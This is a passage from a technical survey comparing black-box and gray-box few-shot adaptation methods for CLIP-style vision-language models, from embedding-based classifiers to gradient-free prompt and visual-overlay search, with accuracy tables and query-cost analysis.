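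One experiment replaced the downloaded CLIP with text embeddings from OpenAI's commercial service and image embeddings from local encoders trained without text. The best of the three encoders, MoCo v3, averaged 66.9% accuracy with 16 images per class, while a linear classifier trained on its image embeddings alone reached 60.0%. With five crops per image instead of one, the lead shrank from 6.9 points to 2.4. Class-name embeddings from an unrelated text model therefore helped, but less when there was more image data.

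### One image per class

LFA's lead over CoOp disappears as labelled images become scarce. Ouali's team published results for 4, 8 and 16 images per class, and Liu and colleagues tested one. The averages below are for ResNet-50 over the 11 datasets.

| Images per class | Zero-shot CLIP | CoOp | LFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.8% | 59.6% | 56.4% |
| 4 | 58.8% | 66.5% | 66.6% |
| 8 | 58.8% | 70.0% | 71.1% |
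| 16 | 58.8% | 73.4% | 74.8% |

With one image per class, LFA does worse than zero-shot CLIP with a hand-written prompt, though results vary by dataset. It gains 23 points on EuroSAT and 9 on Flowers102, but loses 14 on both Food101 and StanfordCars. With four images per class, it still does worse than zero-shot CLIP on OxfordPets and Food101.

Part of the reason is the size of the matrix. ResNet-50's embeddings have 1,024 numbers, so W has more than a million entries, while a 1-shot training set for OxfordPets has only 37 images. Countless matrices map those 37 embeddings exactly to their targets but give different results for other images. A single photograph also mixes features typical of the class with accidental ones, such as the sofa behind the cat. With 16 photographs per class, the accidental features partly average out, but with one there is no way to separate them from the typical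 ones. LFA has little protection against overfitting to them, because the re-ranking loss doesn't penalise W for moving away from the identity matrix. Cross-validation, the usual way of choosing β, also fails here, because holding back labelled images would leave some classes with none.

Embeddings are still useful when data is scarce. In the comparison by Liu's team, Cross-Modal Adaptation averaged 64.7% with one image per class. It trains a linear classifier on the same kind of embeddings as LFA, but treats each class name's text embedding as another labelled example.

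Bensaid, Ben Ayed and colleagues (2026), in *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models*, explain why this helps. They treat a class as having a true centre m in the embedding space. Images scatter around m with variance σ², and the text embedding t misses it with variance τ² (here τ has nothing to do with temperature). Given n images with average x̄, the best estimate of the centre is

m̂ = (n x̄ + κt)/(n + κ), with κ = σ²/τ²

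A class name therefore counts as much as κ images. For CLIP, κ is about 4, so the name should carry 80% of the weight with one image per class and 20% with 16. LFA's refinement has no such weighting rule, and with one image per class it can drift far from the text embeddings.

Their own method, TASP (Text-As-Shot Probe), is a linear classifier trained with each class name treated as extra training images. Training also penalises moving away from the text embeddings, less strongly as n grows. The training problem is convex, so any minimum is global, and solving it takes a tenth of a second on average once the embeddings are ready. With ViT-B/16, TASP averages 71.1% with one image per class and 81.4% with 16. The latter is practically the same as LFA's average, so the choice between them matters little when there are plenty of images.

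A better encoder matters much more. On PE-Core-L, a newer and larger CLIP-style model, TASP reaches 87.1% and 91.4%, and the zero-shot classifier alone gets 83.8%. Bensaid's team downloaded the encoders they tested, but the method needs only embeddings. A customer of a strong embedding service may therefore do better than someone who has the old CLIP's weights.

### Adding a prompt learned without exact gradients

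LFA does not change the text prompt. Two later methods also learn a soft prompt, which they feed into the closed encoder and tune by trial and error. They use exact gradients to train a small module that processes the encoder's output.

*Black-Box Tuning of Vision-Language Models with Effective Gradient Approximation* (Guo, Wei and colleagues, 2023) introduces collaborative black-box tuning (CBBT), which alternates between training a prompt and training an adapter. The prompt is a single vector of 512 numbers. At each prompt-training step, CBBT tries 256 random changes to it and estimates the gradient from the resulting losses. Longer prompts helped little or did harm unless the number of trials also grew. The adapter is trained on the returned image embeddings. It can be a small network that adjusts them (CLIP-Adapter) or a cache of labelled examples that raises the scores of classes whose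 examples resemble a new image (Tip-Adapter).

With ViT-B/16 and 16 images per class, CBBT's learned prompt alone averaged 75.5%, compared with 77.0% for a one-vector CoOp prompt trained with exact gradients. Adding CBBT's prompt to Tip-Adapter raised the average only from 81.7% to 81.9%, although learning the prompt is the more resource-intensive half of the method. Adding it to the weaker CLIP-Adapter raised the average from 80.4% to 81.0%.

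CBBT needs a service that accepts prompt vectors and returns image embeddings. Each trial changes the embeddings of all the classes, so one training step on ImageNet requires the service to encode more than 250,000 class prompts.

CraFT (Collaborative Fine-Tuning), which Wang, Liang and colleagues (2024) describe in *Connecting the Dots*, works without embeddings. The service returns only predictions, one score per class. CraFT learns four prompt vectors, but instead of searching all 2,048 of their numbers it searches 512 numbers z and computes the prompt as p₀ + Az, where p₀ is an ordinary starting prompt and A is a fixed random matrix. The search method, CMA-ES, repeatedly samples a group of candidates and shifts its sampling towards those with the lowest loss. Behind the service, a three-layer network R corrects the scores Y:

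Y_final = Y + R(Y)

The user trains R by ordinary gradient descent. The search keeps changing the prompt while R is learning to correct the resulting output, so the two can interfere with each other. CraFT therefore adds a penalty to both losses when the corrected predictions move far from the uncorrected ones. With ResNet-50, the averages across 11 datasets were as follows.

| What CraFT trains | 1-shot | 16-shot |
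|---|---|---|
| Nothing (zero-shot CLIP) | 58.8% | 58.8% |
| Prompt only | 50.2% | 65.4% |
| Correction network only | 54.5% | 69.3% |
| Both, without coordination | 51.5% | 68.2% |
| Both, with coordination | 59.5% | 71.2% |

With one image per class, the full method beats a hand-written prompt by less than a point, and either half alone does harm.

CraFT's budget of 8,000 queries involves a lot of computation because each query scores one candidate prompt on the whole training set. The service has to store the user's images and, on ImageNet, encode 1,000 class prompts for each candidate, or eight million in all. Training on ImageNet took 1 hour 44 minutes, not much less than CoOp's 2 hours 3 minutes.

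With ViT-B/16 and 16 images per class, CraFT averages 75.8%, more than five points below LFA, even though it also tunes the prompt. The gap is widest on EuroSAT, at 15 points. A EuroSAT prediction contains only ten numbers, while the image embedding contains 512, so much of the information that could separate the classes is probably lost before the prediction reaches CraFT's correction network.

### Learning one dataset after another

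All these tests adapt the model to one dataset at a time. *Black-Box Continual Learning for Vision-Language Models* (Li, Fang and colleagues, June 2026) sets a harder task. The user adapts the model to ten datasets in sequence, then classifies images from any of them, choosing among all the classes at once. The service returns embeddings or raw scores, and the user can't inspect the model or send gradients through it.

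Li's team call their method BETA, though it is unrelated to Zhang and colleagues' BETA. Li's method gives each class its own vector, which starts as the text embedding of the class name, and the user trains this vector with exact gradients. To avoid forgetting, the method summarises the image embeddings of each finished class as a mixture of four Gaussian distributions. While learning the next dataset, it also trains on artificial embeddings drawn from these mixtures, so it needs no stored photographs. During testing, it slightly adjusts the class vectors using images it classifies with at least 95% confidence.

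After training on the full training sets of all ten datasets, the new method averaged 85.4% accuracy, compared with 64.3% for LFA, 65.3% for CBBT and 61.0% for zero-shot CLIP. The comparison with LFA and CBBT favours the new method because neither has a defence against forgetting. LFA uses a single matrix for every class, so fitting it to aircraft also changes the scores for flowers. Primal-RAIL, which was designed for continual learning and is a fairer comparison, reached 82.8%. The new method's trained class vectors reached 78.4% on their own, which accounts for most of its gain over zero-shot CLIP. Rehearsal with artificial embeddings raised this to 85.3%, and the adjustment during testing added 0.1 points.

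On a slightly different sequence of datasets, the method scored 86.0%, and LADA, the best method with access to the model's internals, scored 86.9%. Access to the weights therefore added about one percentage point on this task. The final average doesn't show that the method can reduce accuracy on datasets it hasn't learned yet. Before it learned Food101, its accuracy on that dataset averaged 76.2%, compared with 85.3% for zero-shot CLIP, because it mistook some images of unlearned classes for classes it had already learned.

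### The argument over the name

Ouali's team call LFA the first black-box method for few-shot adaptation of vision-language models. They call it black-box because the user never accesses the weights, and they expected more companies to offer models only as services. Li's team also define black-box by what the user can't access, namely the model's parameters, architecture and gradients. They add that a service is more restrictive than a frozen model on the user's own machine, where the user could still read the internal values or insert new layers.

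Others consider access to embeddings too much to assume. Liu's team list LFA among "oracle white-box approaches", and Guo's team write that it "liberalizes" the black-box setting, although CBBT's adapter relies on the same embeddings. Wang and colleagues give two reasons for returning only predictions. First, a rival could steal the model by training a copy on its embeddings. Second, LFA needs separate image and text encoders, and some models, such as ALBEF and KOSMOS-1, mix the two inputs internally, so they have no matching pair of embeddings to align.

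The first objection gives an owner a reason to withhold embeddings, and the second is a real limit on where LFA works. But a user who receives embeddings still doesn't have the weights, so "white-box" is the wrong word for LFA and "gray-box" is a better one. CraFT is gray-box too, despite its stricter output, because it sends learned vectors where a customer could send only words. LFA is the more realistic of the two because it needs only embeddings, which companies already sell.

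## Learning a change to the image from estimated gradients: BlackVIP

BlackVIP (Black-Box Visual Prompting) learns an overlay to add to each image, since a service that doesn't accept prompt vectors can still accept altered images. It is a black-box method because it only sends images to the service and reads the probabilities that come back. The idea of steering a fixed network by changing its input began as a way to attack networks.

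### From attack to adaptation

In *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) left networks' weights unchanged but made them do a task they were never trained for. They attacked six networks that sort photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The attacker places a small picture in the middle of a large one, fills the border with a learned pattern, and uses a fixed table to translate the network's predicted class into an answer to the new task. In one test, the task was to count the white squares in the small picture, from one to ten. The first ten ImageNet classes stood for the numbers, so "white shark" meant three and "ostrich" meant ten.

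The border is

P = tanh(W ⊙ M)

where W holds the learned numbers, M is 0 in the middle and 1 in the border, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The function tanh keeps every pixel value between −1 and 1. The same border goes around every picture. *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited* (2022) writes the whole scheme as G ≈ h_out ∘ F ∘ h_in, where F is the original task, G the new one, and the two h's convert the inputs and the answers.

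Elsayed's team had white-box access and trained the border by backpropagation. The reprogrammed networks counted squares with at least 97.6% accuracy, read handwritten digits with 95% to 98%, and sorted small photographs into ten classes with 59% to 69%. Shuffling the pixels made the digits unrecognisable as images but left accuracy at about 97%. Adversarial training, a standard defence in which the owner trains the network on adversarial images, made almost no difference. The attack seems to depend on what a network has already learned, because five of the six networks reached only 10% to 45% on digits when their weights were random, though the sixth reached 93%.

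The attack also needs a non-linear network. In a linear model, the border would add a fixed amount to each class's score, whatever the picture. This could favour one class but couldn't change how the model treats the picture.

Elsayed and colleagues worried about people stealing computing time from public services or using them for tasks their owners forbid. Their attack needed the model's weights, so it was a limited threat to a closed service. Tsai, Chen and Ho (2020), in *Transfer Learning without Knowing*, removed that requirement and applied the technique to a legitimate task, classifying medical images when few labelled ones exist. Their method, BAR (black-box adversarial reprogramming), estimates the gradient from the service's outputs. It also assigns several of the model's original classes to each new class and averages their probabilities. For example, the average probability of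 tench, goldfish and hammerhead could serve as the score for "autism".

With a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, BAR scored 70.3% at recognising autism from brain scans, 79.3% at grading diabetic eye disease and 81.7% at classifying skin lesions. Training the same border with true gradients gave 73.0%, 80.5% and 82.1%. BAR beat fine-tuning on all three tasks, but the fine-tuning was a weak baseline because it followed a software tutorial and did little better than guessing on the brain scans. In a trial on Clarifai's content-moderation service, BAR reached 67.3% accuracy on the brain scans with 23,800 single-image queries, which cost $23.

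With CLIP, the user types the new class names instead of matching old labels to new ones, so only the change to the image has to be learned.

### Estimating thousands of slopes from two losses

Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), which James Spall published in 1992, changes all the adjustable numbers at once. It draws a random direction Δ, then measures the loss L a small step c forwards and the same step backwards from the current parameters φ. Its estimate of slope number i is

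ĝᵢ = [L(φ + cΔ) − L(φ − cΔ)] / (2cΔᵢ)

This takes two evaluations of the loss, however many parameters there are.

The loss x² + 3y has a true gradient of (2, 3) at the point (1, 2). With a step of 0.1 in the direction (1, 1), the loss is 7.51 at (1.1, 2.1) and 6.51 at (0.9, 1.9). Dividing the difference of 1 by 0.2 gives an estimate of (5, 5). In the direction (1, −1), the loss is 6.91 at (1.1, 1.9) and 7.11 at (0.9, 2.1). The difference is −0.2, which gives an estimate of (−1, 1). Both estimates are far off, and the second has the wrong sign for x, but their average is the true gradient, (2, 3).

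The errors arise because x and y moved together, and SPSA attributes the whole change in loss to each of them. In the direction (1, 1), the estimate for x is its own slope of 2 plus y's slope of 3, and in the direction (1, −1) it is 2 minus 3. Over many random directions, the contributions from y's slope cancel. *Robust Adaptation of Foundation Models with Black-Box Visual Prompting* (Oh, Seo et al., 2024) shows that, in general, the estimate equals ΔΔᵀ times the true gradient, plus an error of order c². When the entries of Δ are +1 or −1 at random, ΔΔᵀ averages to the identity matrix, so the estimate is right on average.

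A single estimate can still be almost entirely noise. With p parameters, each estimated slope also includes contributions from the slopes of the other p − 1, and the typical error is √(p − 1) times as long as the true gradient. That factor is 1 in the example, but about 95 for 9,000 parameters and 263 for 69,000. Averaging five estimates divides it by √5, which reduces 95 to 42, so most of each update is still random. Training can make progress because the random parts tend to cancel over many small steps while the useful part accumulates. Even a small step against the bad estimate (−1, 1) lowers the loss slightly, though it moves x the wrong way and only y the right way.

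BAR's estimator compares the loss at each changed point with the loss at the current one. Trying q directions takes q + 1 evaluations, instead of the 2q needed to measure on both sides, but introduces a small bias. The loss at (1, 2) is 7, so the forward step along (1, 1) alone gives an estimate of 5.1 instead of 5. Measuring on both sides cancels this error, which comes from the curvature of x².

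### A different overlay for each picture

CLIP's usual input is 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, so a frame 30 pixels wide contains 69,840 adjustable values. *BlackVIP* (Oh, Hwang and colleagues, 2023) adjusts far fewer. It trains a small network of about 9,000 parameters, the Coordinator, to generate an overlay that covers the whole image and differs from one image to the next.

The Coordinator starts from the output of a frozen image encoder that runs on the user's own machine. This encoder learned from ImageNet pictures without labels, by filling in hidden patches, and turns each picture into 768 numbers. The Coordinator appends 800 learned numbers that are the same for every picture in the task. It then arranges the 1,568 numbers as a block of 32 × 7 × 7 and expands them through five convolutional layers into an overlay h(x) of the same size as the picture x. The user sends the service

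x̃ = clip(x + εh(x))

where ε, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the overlay and clip keeps the colours within the valid range.

BlackVIP's accuracy depends heavily on the local encoder. On EuroSAT, where zero-shot CLIP gets 47.9%, BlackVIP reached 73.1% with this encoder, 65.2% with one trained on labelled images, and 49.5% with one that had no pre-training. So users of this black-box method still need a good open model that they can run locally, though it doesn't have to be related to CLIP.

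Oh's team also changed how the estimates turn into updates. Their version, SPSA with gradient correction (SPSA-GC), adds momentum:

mᵢ₊₁ = βmᵢ − aᵢ ĝ(φᵢ + βmᵢ)
φᵢ₊₁ = φᵢ + mᵢ₊₁

Here i counts the steps, aᵢ is the learning rate, and m is a running total of earlier updates that shrinks by the factor β at each step. Random errors in the gradient estimates partly cancel in this total. The "correction" comes from estimating the gradient at φᵢ + βmᵢ, where momentum alone would carry the parameters. If the loss is rising there, the new estimate tends to pull the parameters back. Yurii Nesterov proposed this rule for true gradients in 1983.

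On EuroSAT, SPSA-GC raised BlackVIP's accuracy from 69.4% to 73.1%. Oh and colleagues later trained the Coordinator with several optimisers on CLEVR, where the task is to count objects in computer-drawn scenes. BAR's estimator beat plain SPSA, and SPSA-GC beat both, so the momentum probably helps more than the two-sided measurement.

### The original results

Oh and colleagues tested the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP on 14 datasets, with 16 images per class. Zero-shot CLIP averaged 57.6%, BAR 61.4% and BlackVIP 64.0%. A 30-pixel frame reached 58.8% when trained with SPSA-GC and 71.1% when trained with true gradients.

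BlackVIP beat the zero-shot baseline on 13 of the 14 datasets, while BAR beat it on six. This consistency is BlackVIP's best feature, but most of its gains are small. The gains were 22 to 26 points on SVHN (street-view house numbers), EuroSAT and CLEVR, which together account for 84% of the total gain. The average gain on the other 11 datasets was 1.3 points, and the gain on ImageNet was 0.4.

BAR did better than BlackVIP on EuroSAT, on textures and on another set of satellite photographs. The 2024 paper suggests that this is due to spatial frequency. BAR's borders consist mainly of broad, smooth patterns, while BlackVIP's overlays consist mainly of finer ones, which may disturb the overall look of a scene. But BAR was less reliable with other encoders. With ResNet-50, it lowered accuracy on EuroSAT from 37.5% to 26.9%, while BlackVIP raised it to about 50%.

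The 2024 paper also introduces a variant, BlackVIP-SE, that replaces the local encoder with principal component analysis, a standard statistical method that here summarises each picture in 98 numbers. BlackVIP-SE has about 1,000 parameters, roughly halves the running time and averages 63.5%, half a point less than BlackVIP. It beat the zero-shot baseline on all 14 datasets. It looks like the better choice for most users, unless the training pictures contain misleading cues.

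### When the test pictures differ from the training pictures

Two artificial tests based on handwritten digits measured how well the methods cope with changed data. In Biased MNIST, each digit has its own background colour in 80% or 90% of the training pictures but rarely has it in the test pictures, so a classifier that has learned the colours instead of the shapes will fail. In Loc-MNIST, the real digit is at the edge of the picture, and a random fake digit, either the same size or four times as large, is in the centre.

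| Method | Biased MNIST, 80% | Biased MNIST, 90% | Loc-MNIST, same size | Loc-MNIST, large fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 37.6% | 37.3% | 29.7% | 22.7% |
| BAR | 53.3% | 53.1% | 34.0% | 26.1% |
| Frame, SPSA-GC | 60.3% | 53.9% | 16.2% | 25.7% |
| BlackVIP-SE | 55.7% | 55.9% | 62.9% | 55.6% |
| BlackVIP | 66.2% | 62.5% | 69.1% | 60.9% |
| Frame, true gradients | 57.9% | 43.6% | 86.8% | 86.5% |

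Oh's team attributes BlackVIP's lead on Biased MNIST to overlays that adapt to each image. That is probably part of the reason, but the plain frame also did better with estimated gradients than with true ones, by ten points on the harder version. Estimated gradients are noisier, so training with them may fit the misleading colours less thoroughly.

Loc-MNIST is hard for frames because the real digits are 28 pixels wide and lie along the edge, so a 30-pixel frame covers them. A badly trained frame hides the digit the model has to classify, which would explain the 16.2%. When trained with true gradients, the same frame beats BlackVIP by at least 17 points.

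Oh and colleagues also argue from theory that visual prompts protect against small changes to the pixels. Late in training, noise in the gradients keeps the prompt moving around its best value, with a roughly Gaussian distribution. This resembles randomised smoothing, a defence in which the user adds Gaussian noise to an image many times and takes the most common answer. That defence guarantees the same answer for any change to the image smaller than some radius R. For prompted classifiers, the paper gives

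R = ½ √λ_min (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where p_A is a lower bound on the probability of the most likely class, p_B is an upper bound for the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The remaining term, λ_min, is the variance of the prompt in the direction of pixel space where it varies least.

For BlackVIP that variance is zero, because under the paper's linear approximation its 9,000 parameters can move the overlay in at most 9,000 independent directions, while an image has 150,528 pixel values. R is therefore also zero, and the formula guarantees nothing. In practice, the user also applies one finished prompt rather than taking a vote. The experimental evidence is stronger than the theory. On EuroSAT, BlackVIP withstood added noise better than a frame did, although both used true gradients in that test.

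### The 2026 re-test

Zhang and colleagues reran BAR and BlackVIP for the AReS paper, using BlackVIP's published code and its developers' recommended settings. They again used 16 images per class and ViT-B/16. The last column shows results for a frame trained with true gradients. A call is one image sent to the model, and the totals include calls made during testing.

| Dataset | Zero-shot | BAR | BlackVIP | Frame, true gradients |
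|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | 47.9% | 77.3% | 73.3% | 90.9% |
| SVHN | 17.9% | 34.6% | 44.4% | 60.2% |
| SUN397 | 62.6% | 62.4% | 64.5% | 66.7% |
| UCF101 | 66.9% | 64.2% | 68.7% | 74.0% |
| DTD | 43.9% | 46.8% | 45.3% | 62.0% |
| German traffic signs | 21.0% | 21.5% | 21.3% | 65.1% |
| StanfordCars | 65.2% | 63.0% | 65.4% | 66.2% |
| OxfordPets | 89.1% | 88.4% | 89.1% | 90.7% |
| Food101 | 85.9% | 84.4% | 85.9% | 81.6% |
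| Flowers102 | 71.3% | 71.0% | 70.6% | 86.8% |
| Average | 57.2% | 61.4% | 62.9% | 74.4% |
| Calls (millions) | 0.12 | 613 | 754 | 17 |
| Training time (hours) | 0 | 186 | 198 | 10 |

The later BlackVIP scores support the original results, differing from them by at most 0.7 points on the nine datasets that both papers used. On the new dataset, traffic signs, BlackVIP gains only 0.3 points.

EuroSAT and SVHN supply 91% of BlackVIP's total gain. On the other eight datasets, BlackVIP gains 0.6 points on average and BAR loses 0.5.

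The small gains have two causes. On Food101, OxfordPets and StanfordCars, even true gradients help little or do harm, and Zhang's team suspects that changing the pixels can't help much on such tasks. On Flowers102 and the traffic signs, good visual prompts exist, since training with true gradients gains 16 and 44 points respectively, but the search with estimated gradients doesn't find them. EuroSAT and SVHN have only ten classes each, compared with 43 kinds of traffic sign and 102 kinds of flower, so perhaps the noisy search can find only coarse corrections.

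The lost accuracy comes from estimating the gradients, not from the Coordinator. When Oh and colleagues trained the Coordinator with true gradients, it averaged 64.6% on SVHN, CLEVR and OxfordPets, slightly more than the frame's 63.8%. With estimated gradients, it averages 56.9% on the same three datasets. More labelled images don't close the gap. On EuroSAT, Zhang's team measured 69.3% for BlackVIP with four images per class and 72.9% with 32.

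These comparisons may be unfair to BAR. Tsai's team used between 25 and 65 random directions per step in their main experiments and found that 15 gave poor accuracy. The CLIP tests limited BAR to five. More directions might have improved its scores, but each one adds to the number of calls.

### Where 754 million calls come from

The *Supplementary for Black-Box Visual Prompting for Robust Transfer Learning* gives the training settings. At each step, BlackVIP averages five estimates, and each estimate needs two evaluations, so each training image requires ten calls per pass. Training makes 5,000 passes over most datasets, 2,500 over StanfordCars and 1,000 over SUN397. For the ten datasets in the re-test, this totals 503 million calls. The published total of 754 million matches 15 calls per image per pass, which suggests that the software evaluates the loss a third time for each estimate.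 Removing that extra evaluation could probably save a third of the calls.

That would still be about 30 times as many as the frame needed when it was trained with true gradients. Oh and colleagues found that true gradients reach the same accuracy in one-fiftieth of the iterations.

The BlackVIP paper reports a much more encouraging result, that 10,000 queries, costing $12 at Clarifai's list prices, can roughly double zero-shot accuracy. At ten calls per image, 10,000 single-image calls would cover EuroSAT's 160 training images only six times. Six passes seem too few with such noisy estimates. The 10,000 figure may count each batch of up to 128 images as one query, in which case the real bill would be up to 128 times as high.

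Even after training, every new picture also needs an overlay from the local encoder and a call to the service. In Zhang's trial, BlackVIP gained only 0.7 points on GPT-4o, which is not very sensitive to small image changes.

If a service returns embeddings, it is possible to get better results than BlackVIP's with far fewer calls. On EuroSAT, with the same number of labelled images, LFA reached 87.3% accuracy after embedding 800 crops, while BlackVIP reached 73.3% after about 12 million calls.

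## Searching for prompt vectors on a query budget: BPT-VLM, ZIP and ZOMP

BPT-VLM, ZIP and ZOMP tune soft prompts for CLIP without gradients. They feed trial vectors into the encoders, measure the loss on labelled images, and use it to choose the next vectors. BlackVIP searches for image overlays in a similar way and needs millions of calls to the model for each dataset. ZIP and ZOMP use only 5,000 queries per dataset, although each query covers a whole batch of images.

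### Why extra vectors hurt the search

CoOp's 16 vectors contain 8,192 numbers, which are easy to optimize with gradient descent. In *ZIP*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2025) tested how prompt size affects training with and without access to gradients. They trained prompts of 1, 8 and 64 vectors (512, 4,096 and 32,768 numbers), once with exact gradients and once with SPSA, which estimates the gradient by changing all the numbers at once and comparing two losses. With exact gradients, 8 vectors beat one on most datasets. With SPSA, extra vectors slowed training and lowered accuracy, and a single vector usually did best. SVHN and CLEVR were exceptions to both patterns, and UCF101 was an exception to the second.

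The noise in the estimates explains this. Let g be the true gradient, ĝ the estimate, and λ the strongest curvature of the loss in any direction. A step of size η changes the loss, on average, by at most

−η‖g‖² + ½λη² E‖ĝ‖²

where E stands for the average over the random directions. The first term is progress and the second is the damage from overshooting. Because the estimate is right on average, noise leaves the first term alone, but it makes the second much larger. Averaging N random directions in d dimensions gives

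E‖ĝ‖² = (d + N − 1)/N × ‖g‖²

Park's team simplify the factor to d/N, which is nearly the same when d is large. The best step size is then about N/(λd), and the guaranteed progress is N‖g‖²/(2λd). With an exact gradient, the guaranteed progress is ‖g‖²/(2λ), which is d/N times as much. With five directions per step, d/N is about 100 for one vector, 820 for 8 and 6,550 for 64.

These figures describe the worst case, in which the loss curves equally strongly in every direction. Real networks may be easier to search. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, found that pre-trained language models have a very low intrinsic dimension, meaning that tuning a small set of numbers can work as well as tuning every parameter. If the same holds for CLIP's prompts, a search could skip most of the dimensions.

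### BPT-VLM: evolution in a random subspace

BPT-VLM relies on this idea. Yu, Chen and colleagues, in *Black-box Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Model as a Service* (2023), put 13 learned vectors into CLIP, some in the text encoder and some among the image encoder's patches. Together the vectors contain roughly 8,000 numbers, but the search covers only 1,000 numbers, z. Two fixed random matrices turn one part of z into the text prompt and the rest into the image prompt:

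p_text = z_text W_text and p_image = z_image W_image

BPT-VLM scales the entries of its random matrix to match the statistics of CLIP's input layers, because a standard random matrix can slow the search.

The search method is CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy). It draws a generation of candidates, 30 by default, from a Gaussian distribution:

z ~ m + σ N(0, C)

Here m is the centre of the search, σ is the step size, and C is a covariance matrix that sets the shape of the candidate distribution. CMA-ES scores every candidate, moves m to the average of the best ones, and stretches C in the directions that produced them. Over many generations, the distribution moves towards low loss and lines up with valleys in the loss. Since z covers both prompts, C can capture which changes to the text prompt work well with which changes to the image prompt.

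The search is limited to a small subspace because the matrix C has d² entries. Searching all 8,000 numbers would require 64 million entries, while searching 1,000 requires one million. On Caltech101, searches in smaller subspaces converged faster but ended with a higher loss, and going beyond 1,000 dimensions brought no clear improvement. A "deep" variant inserts new prompts at each of the encoders' 12 layers and searches one layer's subspace at a time while holding the others fixed.

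With 16 images per class, the deep variant averaged 77.6% on nine datasets, compared with 75.8% for CoOp and 62.6% for hand-written prompts. The lead over CoOp is weak evidence that gradient-free search works better than gradient descent, because the two methods were probably run on different models. Yu and colleagues ran BPT-VLM on the ViT-B/32 encoder, but their ImageNet figures for hand-written prompts and CoOp, 58.18% and 62.95%, match the ones that Zhou's team published for the weaker ResNet-50.

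BPT-VLM also needs many queries. When Park's team limited it to 5,000 queries on 13 datasets, it averaged 55.6%, below the zero-shot baseline of 57.3%. With 20,000 queries, it reached 60.9%.

### ZIP: 417 numbers and a speed limit

ZIP (Zeroth-order Intrinsic-dimensional Prompt-tuning) uses SPSA instead of evolution and shrinks the search space further. It tunes eight text vectors of 512 numbers each, 4,096 in total, and represents them with 417 parameters.

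The first step is a random projection, as in BPT-VLM. A fixed matrix Mᵢ expands a short vector wᵢ into a change to prompt vector i:

θᵢ = θ₀,ᵢ + Mᵢwᵢ

Park's team set a total of 500 dimensions, which gives each of the eight vectors 62 after rounding down, or 496 numbers in all. ZIP then builds the eight short vectors as the columns of a 62 by 8 matrix:

[w₁, …, w₈] = U diag(s) Vᵀ + [u, …, u]

U has 62 × 5 = 310 entries, Vᵀ has 5 × 8 = 40, and s has 5, which makes 355. The vector u, shared by all eight columns, adds 62, for a total of 417.

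Finally, ZIP limits the length of each update. If the estimated gradient is longer than √417 ≈ 20.4, ZIP scales it down to that length. Park's team chose the square root of the dimension because the typical length of an SPSA estimate grows in proportion to it. The argument is loose, since the typical length also depends on the length of the true gradient and the number of directions averaged. But when the team tried thresholds from 1 to 417, 20.4 was close to the best on most datasets, so users don't have to tune it. Clipping made little difference on SVHN, DTD and CLEVR.

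With 5,000 queries, ZIP averaged 63.4% on the 13 datasets, while BlackVIP, BAR and BPT-VLM all scored slightly below the zero-shot baseline. ZIP reached 64.7% with 20,000 queries. It starts from a prompt learned on other tasks, which gives it a small advantage over a search from scratch.

Ablations by Park and colleagues suggest that this success depends more on how the prompts are parameterized than on the lower dimension, which they present as the main reason. Random projection to 500 dimensions gave 57.6%, barely above the zero-shot baseline. Adding the factors U, s and V raised accuracy to 60.2%, and the advantage remained when both versions had 417 parameters. Adding the shared vector u raised accuracy to about 62.4%, even though it made the search larger.

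The diagonal s is the oddest part because it doesn't let the search reach any new prompts. Multiplying its five numbers into U would give the same matrix. The table shows average accuracy with and without the diagonal and clipping, and every variant includes the shared vector.

| | No clipping | Clipping |
|---|---|---|
| No diagonal | 58.6% | 58.9% |
| Diagonal | 58.0% | 62.5% |

The diagonal and clipping each help little alone, but together they add nearly four points. The diagonal changes how far a given random step moves the prompt. Perhaps it makes some steps much larger, which helps only if clipping limits the most extreme ones.

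### ZOMP: a search that grows

Ghiasvand, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ZOMP*, went in the opposite direction. ZOMP (Zeroth-Order Multimodal Prompt tuning), from August 2026, inserts four new vectors at each of the first nine layers of both encoders. At each layer, it writes the image prompt and the text prompt as products that share a factor:

P_image = U V_image and P_text = U V_text

U has four rows, one for each prompt vector, and r columns. V_image has r rows of 768 numbers, and V_text has r rows of 512. With r = 1, the four image vectors at a layer are all multiples of a single vector, and so are the four text vectors. With r = 4, U is a 4 by 4 matrix, and the products can represent any set of prompts.

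ZOMP searches with r = 1 for the first 20% of the budget and with r = 4 after that. The numbers to search are

9 × r × (4 + 768 + 512) = 11,556r

so the search starts with 11,556 numbers and ends with 46,224. That is slightly more than the 46,080 in the prompts themselves. The rows of V start at zero, so new ones leave the prompts unchanged when the search expands, and the old ones keep their values and momentum. Each update averages five SPSA estimates and costs ten queries, so the whole budget pays for 500 updates, 100 of them with r = 1. The momentum rule comes from BlackVIP.

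Ghiasvand's team compared the methods on 13 datasets with the ViT-B/16 encoder, 16 images per class and 5,000 queries. RESISC45 contains aerial photographs of 45 kinds of scene.

| Dataset | Zero-shot | BAR | BPT-VLM | BlackVIP | ZIP | ZOMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | 93.2% | 91.8% | 89.1% | 92.5% | 93.1% | 94.8% |
| OxfordPets | 89.1% | 87.8% | 89.6% | 88.4% | 91.9% | 93.0% |
| Flowers102 | 70.8% | 69.9% | 66.9% | 69.4% | 69.3% | 76.5% |
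| Food101 | 85.9% | 83.7% | 84.0% | 84.0% | 86.1% | 87.1% |
| FGVCAircraft | 24.8% | 21.7% | 24.0% | 23.6% | 26.0% | 28.2% |
| SUN397 | 62.6% | 60.8% | 53.5% | 61.9% | 62.2% | 68.4% |
| DTD | 44.1% | 40.0% | 44.7% | 43.1% | 47.8% | 56.4% |
| SVHN | 19.2% | 19.7% | 33.0% | 30.2% | 43.3% | 51.4% |
| EuroSAT | 48.4% | 61.6% | 61.1% | 54.7% | 64.6% | 80.4% |
| RESISC45 | 57.2% | 49.9% | 59.9% | 57.1% | 65.5% | 73.5% |
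| CLEVR | 15.2% | 16.0% | 19.9% | 29.5% | 24.8% | 35.1% |
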